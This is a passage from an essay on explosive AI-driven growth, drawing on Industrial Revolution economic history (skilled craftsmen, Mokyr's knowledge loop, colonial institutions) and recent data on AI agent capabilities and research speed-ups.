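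So AI would have to get much more output from each dollar of capital. It could do this partly by using existing equipment for longer. A factory that runs eight hours a day because its workers go home could run for twenty-four with robots. Ignoring the cost of the robots and the extra wear, that would cut its capital-output ratio from 3 to 1. AI could also make capital cheaper to build. If robots halved the cost of every machine and building, a ratio of 3 would become 1.5, and the required investment share would fall from 105 percent to about 53.

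Better technology could also lower the ratio more gradually. Suppose output grows by 30 percent a year while capital grows by only 10 percent, because AI keeps finding better ways to use capital. Starting from a ratio of 3, the economy would have to invest 45 percent of its output in the first year. After five years the ratio would be 1.3, and the economy would have to invest less than 20 percent. The formula rules out explosive growth only if each machine keeps producing about as much as it does now.

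Chips make the problem harder because they lose their value quickly. If the computing equipment in a campus lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty-five, average depreciation is about 15 percent a year. An economy that consisted of such campuses would have to invest 45 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year, even with a capital-to-output ratio of 1.

To reach that ratio, a $41 billion campus would have to add about $41 billion a year to output. AI companies seem to be a long way from this. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $108 billion of services a year, while the United States spends nearly eight times as much on data centers and their equipment. The comparison is rough, because those data centers also serve other companies and many are too new to have earned much. Customers may also gain more from AI than they pay for it. But *Artificial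 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), mostly completed in June 2026, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity across the economy still appeared small.

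## Skilled workers: scarce craftsmen and copied AI workers

Early mill owners needed little capital, but they struggled to find people who could build their machines and keep them running. James Watt had the same trouble with the steam engine. When a partner asked him to name the main obstacle to building engines, Watt wrote back that "it is always smith-work." He built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, and its flimsy, badly fitting cylinder held him up for years. He made headway only after he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham in 1774.

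In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) argue that Britain industrialized first largely because it had unusually many skilled craftsmen. The first spinning jenny was a simple wooden machine that any competent carpenter could make. Richard Arkwright's spinning frame was much harder to build because it had metal rollers and meshing gears. A watchmaker named John Kay made its clockwork, and an instrument maker in Warrington lent a smith and a watch-tool maker to make the heavier parts.

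Insurers classified a mill's equipment by the craft that produced it. "Millwright's work" covered the water wheel and the shafts that carried its power, while "clockmaker's work" covered the machines. One textile mill was insured for £2,950 in 1799, including £350 for millwright's work and £950 for clockmaker's work. Toolmakers supplied the files and lathes that both crafts relied on.

### Why skill moved with people

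Codified knowledge is knowledge that one person can write down and another can use. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its owner cannot fully put into words. A furnace man, for example, had to keep a large furnace evenly hot for days with coal whose chemistry and ash content varied from pit to pit. The historian J. R. Harris called such skills "unanalysable pieces of expertise."

Written theory did not make up for missing craftsmen. In 1790 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony published a better textbook on machinery than anything in English. Yet even with strong government support, French steelmakers could not match the crucible steel that Benjamin Huntsman had developed around 1740, though his neighbors in Sheffield soon copied it. In his lecture *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* (2019), Mokyr argues that Britain's best engineers, instrument makers and millwrights were better than those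 anywhere else and turned inventors' blueprints and models into working machines.

Craftsmen passed on tacit knowledge through apprenticeship. A boy of about fourteen joined a master, usually for seven years, and his family often paid a fee. English guilds were weak by the late seventeenth century, so a growing trade could take on more apprentices quickly. But training was still too slow for employers who needed a mechanic immediately, and many preferred to hire one away from another employer. In 1791, Boulton asked the engineer John Rennie to lend him a man for nine days, but Rennie had none to spare because Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his best workmen.

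### Which counties industrialized

Kelly and colleagues tested their argument on the 41 counties of England by asking what could have predicted the share of men working in textiles in each county in 1831. Nobody had counted mechanics in the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census, which lists occupations by age. They calculated what share of the men in their sixties born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers. Most men of that age had started their apprenticeships in the 1790s.

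In their 2020 working paper, this measure of skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain about 70 percent of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles. The elasticity for skill is about 2, so a county with 10 percent more mechanics had a share about 21 percent higher. The elasticity for wages is about −6, so a county with 10 percent higher wages had a share about 44 percent lower. Literacy, local banks and nearness to coal added almost no explanatory power.

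On this account, trade explains the pattern. As transport became cheaper, counties with good soil sold more food, while counties with poor soil and low wages turned to manufacturing. Some of those counties made nails or coarse cloth and gained few skills from it. Others made watches, tools and castings, so they already had workers with the right skills when machines arrived. Gloucestershire dominated English woollens in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and by 1851 West Yorkshire had taken over the trade. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 percent in industrial counties and 15 to 25 percent in farming ones, while prices rose by about 50 percent. Real wages therefore rose by roughly a quarter in the industrial north and fell by about a fifth in the farming south.

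The men in the census learned their trades after the first cotton mills had opened, so the mills might have created the mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where many masters competed for boys. When they predict skill from fees alone, the elasticity rises to 3.2, but the standard error is 1.2, so it could easily still be 2.

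Their choice of skill measure is a bigger worry. Watchmakers are central to their explanation, yet the number of watchmakers in a county poorly predicts its textile employment. They reply that by 1851 men trained by watchmakers were calling themselves toolmakers or machine builders. That is plausible, but a measure that worked when similar ones failed deserves some suspicion, especially with only 41 counties. The measure also fails to predict employment in metallurgy, where coal and a long local tradition mattered more.

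### Did skill bring machines, or machines skill?

Two other studies try to settle the order of events. *The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2021) compares the number of watermills in each English district in 1086, as recorded in William the Conqueror's Domesday Book, with the number of apprentices to millwrights and similar craftsmen there between 1710 and 1750. Each additional mill per 10,000 people in 1086 was associated with 0.14 more apprentices per 10,000 people in the later period.

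Good streams could explain both numbers, so Mokyr and colleagues controlled for a long list of geographical features, and the result hardly changed. They also looked at mills abandoned after the Black Death. Few of these came back, as one would expect if a mill's survival depended on more than its site. They estimate that craftsmen account for 30 to 70 percent of the old mills' effect on early industry. That range is wide, and the study stops in 1750, before the factories, so it is better evidence that skill could persist in one place for centuries than that skill started the Industrial Revolution.

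De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, in *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution* (2020), study the opposite effect, that of steam engines on skills. They counted the steam engines in each county by 1800 and found more skilled workers where there were more engines. They predicted the number of engines from the presence of coal-bearing rock, because rich people might have bought engines in places that already had skilled workers. They conclude that the engines raised the share of skilled workers but lowered literacy and school enrolment, and widened the literacy gap between men and women. In their VoxEU summary, *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution*, they suggest that unskilled farm workers moved up into skilled factory jobs.

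De Pleijt and colleagues assume that coal affected skill only through steam engines. But Kelly and colleagues argue that coal gave forges cheap heat, and so helped produce skilled metalworkers for centuries before steam engines existed. If Kelly and colleagues are right, coal raised skill independently of engines, and the estimated effect of engines is too large. Skill and machines most likely encouraged each other. Manchester's cotton mills, for example, needed so many iron parts that by the 1820s the city led the world in machine tools.

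### Allen's case for high wages and cheap coal

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen instead attributes Britain's lead to expensive labor and cheap coal, which made employers want machines. Suppose a machine costs £10 a year to own and run and saves 300 days of work. If a day's work costs 10 pence, the machine saves £12.50 and is worth buying. At 6 pence it saves only £7.50, so nobody develops it. This would also explain why machines spread slowly abroad, since they had to become much more efficient before they were worth buying in low-wage countries.

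The county results seem to contradict this theory, because textile factories grew up where wages were low. Coal also did little to power the early mills. Water supplied about 70 percent of Britain's industrial power in 1800 and coal about 20 percent, and steam engines cost around four times as much per horsepower to install as water power. Kelly and colleagues add that English workers earned more than French ones partly because they got more done. Highly skilled men earned less in England than in France, so a small but steady number of them moved there.

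Allen, however, compares countries. Lancashire's wages could be low for England and still high compared with India's, and a study of English counties can't rule that out. The study does show that expensive labor did not attract factories within England. Allen's argument explains why people might want a machine, but making one also required people with the necessary skills.

### Keeping craftsmen in and getting them out

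British governments plainly thought that skill traveled with people. From 1718 the law forbade recruiting artisans to work abroad, and from the 1770s Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery and tools. The bans sometimes failed. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and built Arkwright-style machines in Rhode Island from memory. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 and ended the machinery ban in 1843.

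In *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014), Erik Hornung measured how skilled immigrants affected productivity in the places that received them. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, many French Protestants, known as Huguenots, settled in Prussia. Hornung matched immigration lists from 1700 with the inputs and outputs of Prussian textile manufactories in 1802. Manufactories in towns that had received more Huguenots were substantially more productive a century later. The refugees might have picked promising towns, so he relied on the fact that many went where the Thirty Years' War had killed much of the population. His results support the idea that migrants brought skills with them, although the Huguenots also brought business contacts and money.

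Later in the nineteenth century, much more technical knowledge could be passed on in writing. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, used British patents to identify the industries that had most to gain from the new techniques. Those industries grew relative to others only in places where people could read technical books in their own language. Japan had few such books until its government paid for a huge translation program, and its exports shifted toward these industries only once it had about as much technical writing as Germany had in 1870. Japan was changing much else at the time, including its schools and its state, so we can't attribute the whole shift to the books. It also hired foreign engineers, who could teach what the books left out.

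### Copying a trained worker

A company that has trained an AI model can copy it in minutes, along with everything it has learned. The company also keeps the benefit of the training, whereas a mill owner who taught a young mechanic might lose him to a rival the next year.

Each copy needs chips and electricity to work, so computing power becomes the limit on the AI workforce. Suppose that every year the amount of computing doubles, and better software and models triple the work each unit of computing can do. The AI workforce, measured by the work it can do, then grows sixfold a year. By comparison, if every master craftsman trains one apprentice at a time for seven years, and nobody dies or retires, the number of masters doubles every seven years.

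| Workforce | Growth per year | After three years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftsmen | 1.1 times | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| AI, more computing only | 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |
| AI, better efficiency only | 3 times | 27 times | 2,187 times |
| AI, both | 6 times | 216 times | 279,936 times |

The growth in the bottom row can't last long. If computing stayed at today's price, doubling it every year would mean doubling the spending too. American data center spending is about 2.5 percent of GDP, and would reach 80 percent after five doublings.

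Adding workers also doesn't help much if they lack equipment. AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the speed-up at Anthropic didn't run into this problem. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about computing as a bottleneck, but still finds it plausible that a shortage will appear later.

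### What the copies can do so far

A large workforce matters only if it can do the job. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon at up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

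The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks do not get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

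METR's tasks also deliberately leave out most tacit knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained so that the test is fair to both people and machines. By its measure, a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project. An experienced employee might need much less time.

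Results from inside companies are accordingly less impressive, though still striking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for running models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the average partly reflects their choices. Naam compares the length of task that agents finish 80 percent of the time and finds that estimates based on METR's measure are 41 times too high for Google's internal work, an even wider gap than at OpenAI.

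A success rate of 46 percent saves less time than it might seem to. If a task takes a person h hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability s, the person spends on average

T = c + (1 − s)h

If a three-hour task needs half an hour of checking, a 46 percent success rate cuts the person's time from 3 hours to 2.1. At 79 percent the time falls to 1.1 hours, and at 25 percent it is 2.75, which is hardly worth the trouble. Because the time saved depends so much on the success rate, we should be careful with the finding that OpenAI runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. That figure measures running time and does not measure how much useful research came out, as Popular AI (2026) observes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*.

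Copying AI workers works best where a computer can check their work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The agents found 34 places where the published argument needed more than a minor correction. Han Yangmei's *AI写下近百万行代码* (China Science Daily, 2026) reports that 15 people had needed six years to formalize a single part of the proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

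No apprenticeship system could have expanded a team that fast. But the mathematicians had already written their arguments down, and the software rejected any step that did not follow. People also did preparatory work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and include the initial plan they gave the agents.

### Skills that a copy does not bring

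Firms rely on much unwritten knowledge, such as why an earlier design failed or which customer will accept a late delivery. A model trained on public text doesn't have this knowledge, and neither do a thousand copies of it. This obstacle may be short-lived. Agents can read a firm's messages and code, and when one learns something useful, the firm can give that knowledge to all the others, which no master could do with his apprentices. Judgment may be slower to acquire. In OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from September, people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. But judgment is improving too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models' designs for evaluations as "borderline above the bar," whereas those of a year ago were clearly below it.

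Physical skill is a harder limit, because copying an AI doesn't add anyone who can do manual work. Data centers need electricians, and an American electrician usually trains for four or five years. If every electrician trained one apprentice at a time for four years and nobody retired, their number would grow by 19 percent a year, too slowly to keep up with explosive growth of 30 percent. To ease this limit, electricians could each supervise more apprentices, builders could do more of the wiring in factories, and an AI could talk beginners through jobs. Robots could remove the limit altogether, since a skill learned by one robot can be copied as easily as any other software, but someone would have to build the robots first.

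Chip factories face the same problem. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. It flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. TSMC already had the money, designs and machines, but it still had to bring in skilled people, as Prussia did with the Huguenots.

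Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n workers each estimate something, the errors of any two have correlation r, and a single worker's error has variance v. If the workers' average guess is right on the whole, the variance of the error in their combined estimate is

v[r + (1 − r)/n]

With independent workers, r is 0 and a large team's error almost vanishes. If r is 0.5, a million copies are about as reliable as two independent workers. Giving copies different instructions and information, or using models from several companies, should lower r. For a job like checking a proof, r hardly matters, because one correct answer is enough. It matters more when a whole industry relies on one model to decide which drug to test or which design to build, since every copy may overlook the same possibility.

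## Scientific culture and the spread of useful knowledge

A good mechanic can copy a machine, and often improve it, without knowing why it works. Mokyr argues that such improvements eventually run out, and that growth lasts only when the people who make things can draw on an expanding understanding of nature.

Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as how to harden steel. Propositional knowledge is knowing how nature behaves and why, such as what carbon does to iron. Craftsmen found most techniques by trial and error, which can lead to dead ends, as Econlib's profile of Mokyr explains. Someone who doesn't know why a technique works has little idea what else to try.

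Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, his Nobel lecture, describes a feedback loop between the two kinds. A simple model shows why the loop matters. Let S be the stock of propositional knowledge and T the stock of techniques. Each year S grows by aT, because better techniques give scientists better instruments, and T grows by bS, because science suggests new techniques. Both stocks then settle into growing at a yearly rate of

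g = √(ab)

If a is 4 percent and b is 1 percent, knowledge grows by 2 percent a year indefinitely. If a is zero, S never changes, and craftsmen add the same amount to T every year. If S and T both start at 100 units, T then grows by one unit a year, which is 1 percent at first but half a percent a century later, when T has doubled.

The model assumes that ideas never get harder to find. If they do, even a closed loop can slow down. Mokyr answers that science "provides ladders to reach higher and higher into the tree," a line Conversable Economist quotes from the published lecture.

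### From air pressure to the steam engine

In Mokyr's best example, seventeenth-century pump makers knew that suction could not lift water more than about ten meters, but not why. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli found the reason with a glass tube of mercury turned upside down in a dish. The mercury fell until the column was about 76 centimeters high, and he concluded that the weight of the air pressing on the mercury in the dish was holding it up. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the same air could support 10.3 meters of water.

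Otto von Guericke then invented the vacuum pump and used it to show how hard air pushes. After he pumped out the air between two metal hemispheres, teams of horses could not pull them apart. The atmosphere presses on a piston half a meter across with the weight of about two tonnes, so anyone who could cheaply empty the cylinder below it would have a powerful machine.

Denis Papin saw that cooling steam could drive a piston. As steam in a cylinder cools, it condenses into a little water and leaves a near-vacuum, so the air outside pushes the piston in. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built a working engine on this principle to pump water out of a mine. Watt later saved a great deal of fuel by cooling the steam in a separate vessel. Scientists also learned from studying the engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, and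 his answer helped found thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design better engines.

The case has two weaknesses. Historians disagree about whether Newcomen knew of Papin's work, and if he didn't, science contributed less to the first practical engine than the sequence suggests. The loop was also slow, taking 181 years from Torricelli to Carnot.

One example can't establish a general pattern, and Koschnick (2025) notes in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* that nobody had tested the feedback loop directly. His earlier thesis, *On the shoulders of science* (2023), supports part of the loop. It concluded that science and technology in England interacted increasingly during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and that by the end of the period this had made technology more innovative.

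### Making knowledge cheap to find

Manufacturers can only use discoveries they hear about. Mokyr uses "Industrial Enlightenment" for the part of the Enlightenment that aimed to apply knowledge of nature to production. It depended on a belief in progress. By 1700 many educated Europeans thought that material life had improved and could keep improving, whereas earlier thinkers had tended to see history as cyclical.

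Early in the seventeenth century, the philosopher Francis Bacon had argued that researchers should study nature with practical problems in mind and make the results easy to obtain. His followers did a great deal to make knowledge easier to obtain. The French academy described the country's trades in more than 13,000 pages. In Birmingham, the Lunar Society brought manufacturers such as Boulton together with scientists. The postal service also improved. Almost every letter within England had gone through London until Ralph Allen, a postal official, organized direct routes.

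Small savings of this kind can change what people bother to look up. Suppose a dyer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a chemistry encyclopedia will save him £100. He would pay up to £5 to consult it, so he won't buy it for £10, but he will pay £1 to join a library that has it.

People who use published knowledge also have to trust it. Natural philosophers earned credit by being the first to publish a discovery, so they had a reason to reveal it. Those who committed fraud or plagiarism risked their reputations. Inventors had different rewards. A patent gave them a temporary monopoly in return for disclosing the details, but only about one in six important inventions had one. Patents could also block other inventors, as when Thomas Savery's patent prevented Newcomen from patenting his own engine. The Society of Arts, founded in 1754, gave medals and small prizes only for inventions without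 patents. Parliament paid Edward Jenner £30,000 for smallpox vaccination. Mokyr thinks that inventors on average probably lost money, but that a few famous fortunes persuaded others to try.

### Readers, members and growth

If access to knowledge mattered, places with more scientifically minded people should have grown faster once new techniques became available. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested this with sales records from a cheap edition of the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work of the Enlightenment. This edition, printed between 1777 and 1779, still cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages. The publisher's secret list records 7,081 subscriptions in France, and 85 of the 193 cities in the study had at least one.

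Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers typically grew by about 67 percent and cities without by about 30 percent. Comparing cities of similar size hardly changes the gap. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. Squicciarini and Voigtländer's summary, *Knowledge elites, enlightenment and industrialisation*, reports that the link between city growth and subscribers per head was almost six times as strong after 1750 as in the preceding three and a half centuries. Neither literacy nor total book sales predicted growth.

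The subscriptions date from almost thirty years after 1750, so early growth might have created the readers. But cities that already had a scientific society before 1750 also grew faster afterward. Wealth is another possible explanation. In Besançon, where a list of names survives, half of the subscribers were nobles or clergy and only 17 percent were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. Yet the number of noble families did not predict growth by itself. More convincing evidence comes from over 14,000 firms in the 1840s. Firms in innovative industries were more productive where there had been more subscribers, while firms in older industries were not, and it is hard to see why wealth alone would produce that difference. Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions as a sign of a local elite interested in science, an interest that may itself have had deeper causes, and don't claim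 that the book caused the growth.

Evidence from Germany tests the role of organizations rather than readers. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, several German rulers set up economic societies that held lectures, kept libraries and offered prizes. *Flow of Ideas* (Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick, 2024) located some 3,300 members of 15 societies and divided the country into squares 15 kilometers wide. In squares with twice the density of members, the number of valuable patents between 1877 and 1914 was 21 percent higher, and the number of exhibitors at the 1873 World's Fair in Vienna was 16 percent higher.

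Members might simply have lived in promising places. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore predicted membership from the distance to the society's meeting place, and the estimate for patents rose to 25 percent. This method is valid only if living near the meeting place didn't raise patenting in other ways. Their evidence from Saxony covers a shorter period. After the Saxon society opened in 1764, pairs of counties that both had members became more likely to start manufactories in the same textile industries, and these pairs had not been converging before. The result supports the idea that members shared knowledge, though in a country that industrialized after Britain and could copy from it.

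*The Diffusion of Knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution* (Galofré-Vilà 2023) compares British counties by their numbers of Masonic lodges, friendly societies (mutual-aid clubs), libraries and booksellers. Counties with one standard deviation more of any of these had a third to a half of a standard deviation more patents or exhibits at the 1851 Great Exhibition in London. The bookseller figures are weak evidence about causes because they date from 1851, when industry had already made many towns large enough to support a bookshop. *Mind over matter* (Dowey 2017) finds similar effects and argues that such organizations grew mainly out of the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment rather than industry.

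### Did English writers believe in progress?

*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of a belief in progress in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. An earlier version (Almelhem, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A computer sorted the vocabulary into 60 topics and measured how much of each book concerned science, religion or political economy. A book's progress score was the share of its words that came from a short list including "progress," "improvement," "advance" and "rise." Its industrial score was based on words in the indexes of Victorian machinery handbooks.

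The languages of science and religion diverged from the mid-eighteenth century onward. Books that combined science with political economy and books that used industrial language both became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. In the earlier version, works of pure science were largely neutral about progress. These findings fit well with Mokyr's emphasis on people who wanted to put science to use.

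Counting words is a crude way to measure belief, though. A word like "rise" can describe prices or rivers, and a writer can mention progress in order to deny it. The dates are also a problem for the theory. The change in scientific writing began around 1750, half a century after Mokyr says belief in progress was widespread. By then Newcomen engines had been pumping water out of mines for decades, so some of these writers may have believed in progress because they could see it.

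### Tinkerers, Frenchmen and merchants

Many famous inventors had little to do with science. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a tinkerer, and so was George Stephenson, who built locomotives. Eighteenth-century scientists did not yet understand combustion or the nature of steel, so they often had little useful advice. Mokyr accepts this but claims that without better science, the early inventions would have been a single burst followed by a slowdown. The theory therefore explains why growth continued in the nineteenth century better than it explains why growth began in the eighteenth.

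France had the science too, and was arguably ahead of Britain in theory. Two explanations of why Britain was first rely on something other than scientific culture. Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to its better craftsmen. *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2024) gives another reason, based on patents from both countries. British inventors worked in technologies that were more central to the innovation network, so their advances did more to help inventors in other fields. A better lathe, for instance, helps people who make engines, looms and guns.

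The economist Deirdre McCloskey also gives ideas the main role, but she stresses attitudes toward commerce and invention. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), she argues that growth took off when people in northwestern Europe stopped despising trade and began to respect merchants and inventors and leave them free to experiment. She argues this largely by ruling out other explanations. Incomes rose at least sixteenfold, far more than trade, saving or safer property could produce. Even if better markets had raised incomes by half, a more than tenfold rise would remain unexplained.

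That arithmetic is a good argument against explaining growth by markets alone, but it doesn't support McCloskey over Mokyr, because new technology could account for the remainder. Mokyr objects that eighteenth-century Britain was heavily regulated and protectionist rather than liberal. He also says that anyone who puts culture ahead of institutions must explain where the ideas came from and why they won, which his own theory only partly does. The long Dutch stagnation is also a problem for McCloskey, because the Dutch honored commerce before the English did. Respect for merchants may well encourage people to try new things, but the Dutch case suggests that it isn't enough to sustain growth.

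### AI research and Mokyr's four conditions

Mokyr's lecture treats AI mainly as a superb research assistant. In the model above, such an assistant could speed up both halves of the loop. If a and b both became five times as large, knowledge would grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2. If only one did, growth would reach about 4.5 percent. AI that proved theorems quickly but depended on slow experiments would therefore miss more than half of the possible gain.

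According to the lecture, new useful knowledge depends above all on four conditions: the most talented people are rewarded and free to challenge accepted ideas, the market for ideas is open and competitive, people can move freely, and the government is neither too controlling nor too absent.

AI agents don't need salaries, tenure or medals, so the first condition hardly matters for the work they do. People still respond to such rewards, which AI may be weakening. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who expects to leave will do so. But training a mathematician takes many years,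 so if large numbers do leave, fewer people in the 2030s will be able to judge which AI-proved theorems are worth knowing.

People can now ask a chatbot what is known about bleaching or bearings for far less than an encyclopedia used to cost. Dowey suggested in 2017 that the falling cost of access to knowledge might speed up innovation in the coming decades.

In mathematics, computer checking has also partly replaced reputation as a reason to trust a result. A reader of an ordinary proof has to trust the author and the referees, or spend months checking it. With a computer-checked proof, the reader needs only to trust the checking software and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. An unknown amateur or an AI can therefore contribute a result that other mathematicians can accept. The older system was good but missed some gaps, such as those Axiom's agents found in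 the classification of finite simple groups. Software can't check in this way that a drug works or that an alloy is strong, because someone has to run the experiment and others have to be able to repeat it.

Scientific openness is declining. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, 2026, announced that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. This keeps the details from criminals, but it also prevents other mathematicians from building on the work. Anthropic gave a broader reason for its redactions in METR's November assessment, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason could apply to almost any good idea in AI research. An eighteenth-century inventor who wanted a patent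 had to describe his machine, but a company that runs its methods on its own computers can sell the results without disclosing anything.

Suppose that five companies each discover different improvements worth 10 percent a year. Each company improves by 61 percent a year if they all publish, but by only 10 percent if they all keep their discoveries secret. The loss from secrecy is smaller in practice, because discoveries overlap, employees change jobs, and companies might do less research if rivals could copy it at once. Secrecy also does little to slow work within a company, where thousands of AI agents can share everything they learn. A single large developer might complete Mokyr's loop by itself, with AI improving the chips and software it runs on, while university researchers fall behind.

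Freedom of movement protected unusual thinkers in early modern Europe because they could look for another patron. When the University of Basel refused Leonhard Euler a professorship, he found a position in Russia and later moved to Berlin at the invitation of Frederick II. A model can run wherever there are suitable chips, so AI labor is more mobile than scholars like Euler were. But if a model's owner dislikes an idea, the model can't take it to a rival. Only human researchers can do that today, and Mokyr worries that hostile immigration policies will make it harder for them to move.

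The last condition, a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent, will partly depend on how officials handle discoveries like the cryptographic ones. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before they told the public, which gave officials time to protect their own networks. A government could also use such warnings to keep useful research secret for years. Europe's rulers found it hard to suppress ideas because scholars and printers could cross a border. Advanced AI research would be easier to control because it depends on large data centers, which are easy to find and can't be moved quickly.

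## Do institutions cause growth or accompany it?

Rich countries tend to have honest courts, secure property and governments that let people start businesses. These institutions may have made them rich, since people invest more when nobody can take the proceeds from them. But judges and land registries cost money, so wealth may also pay for good institutions. Something else, such as schooling or climate, may also produce both. All three explanations predict the same correlation between institutions and income.

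### Settler deaths as a test

To separate cause from effect, researchers need an instrument, which here means something that affects income only through institutions. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) proposed using the death rate that Europeans faced in their colonies. The three shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for their work on institutions.

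Many Europeans settled in colonies where they stayed healthy, and they demanded property rights and elected assemblies like those at home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, a few officials and soldiers ran the colony to extract gold, crops or labor. After independence, the new rulers inherited ways of taking money from people and had little reason to give them up. Europeans knew the risks. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for them, and the government chose Australia instead.

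The method uses two equations:

R = c + b·log M + v

log y = k + a·R + e

M is the yearly number of deaths per 1,000 European soldiers, mostly in the nineteenth century. R is a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. Income per person in 1995 is y. The constants are c and k, and v and e cover everything else. The aim is to find a, the effect of institutions on income.

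Across 64 former colonies, b is −0.61 and a is 0.94 (standard error 0.16). These estimates imply that a colony with twice the mortality of another scores 0.42 points lower on safety and is about a third poorer today. The method attributes the whole income gap to this difference in safety, so a is mortality's effect on income divided by its effect on institutions.

Nigeria scores 5.6 and Chile 7.8. That difference should make Chile about eight times as rich as Nigeria (e^(2.2 × 0.94) ≈ 8). It was actually more than eleven times as rich.

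Comparing institutions and income directly, without the instrument, gives a much smaller value for a, 0.52. This is odd, because if wealth improves institutions, the direct comparison should exaggerate their effect. Acemoglu and colleagues think the direct comparison misses much of the effect because the safety score is such a crude measure of institutions. When they use a second measure of institutions to correct only for this crudeness, a rises to 0.87, so their explanation is plausible. But the instrument would also give too high a value for a if the deadly colonies were poor for some other reason.

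Disease itself is the obvious candidate. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that adults who grew up with malaria and yellow fever were largely immune. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at yearly rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. British troops stationed in Bengal and Madras died at yearly rates of 70 to 170 per 1,000.

### Where the soldiers died

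In a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 a rate from elsewhere. Angola and Uganda, for example, have a rate from a French campaign in western Mali. Mali's own rate comes from an epidemic that killed 49 percent of an expedition in two months. Multiplying that by six gives a yearly rate of 2,940 per 1,000, which is possible because the measure assumes that a new soldier replaces each one who dies. The rates for sixteen Latin American countries rest on the deaths of 19 bishops, scaled up by a factor of 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers in Mexico.

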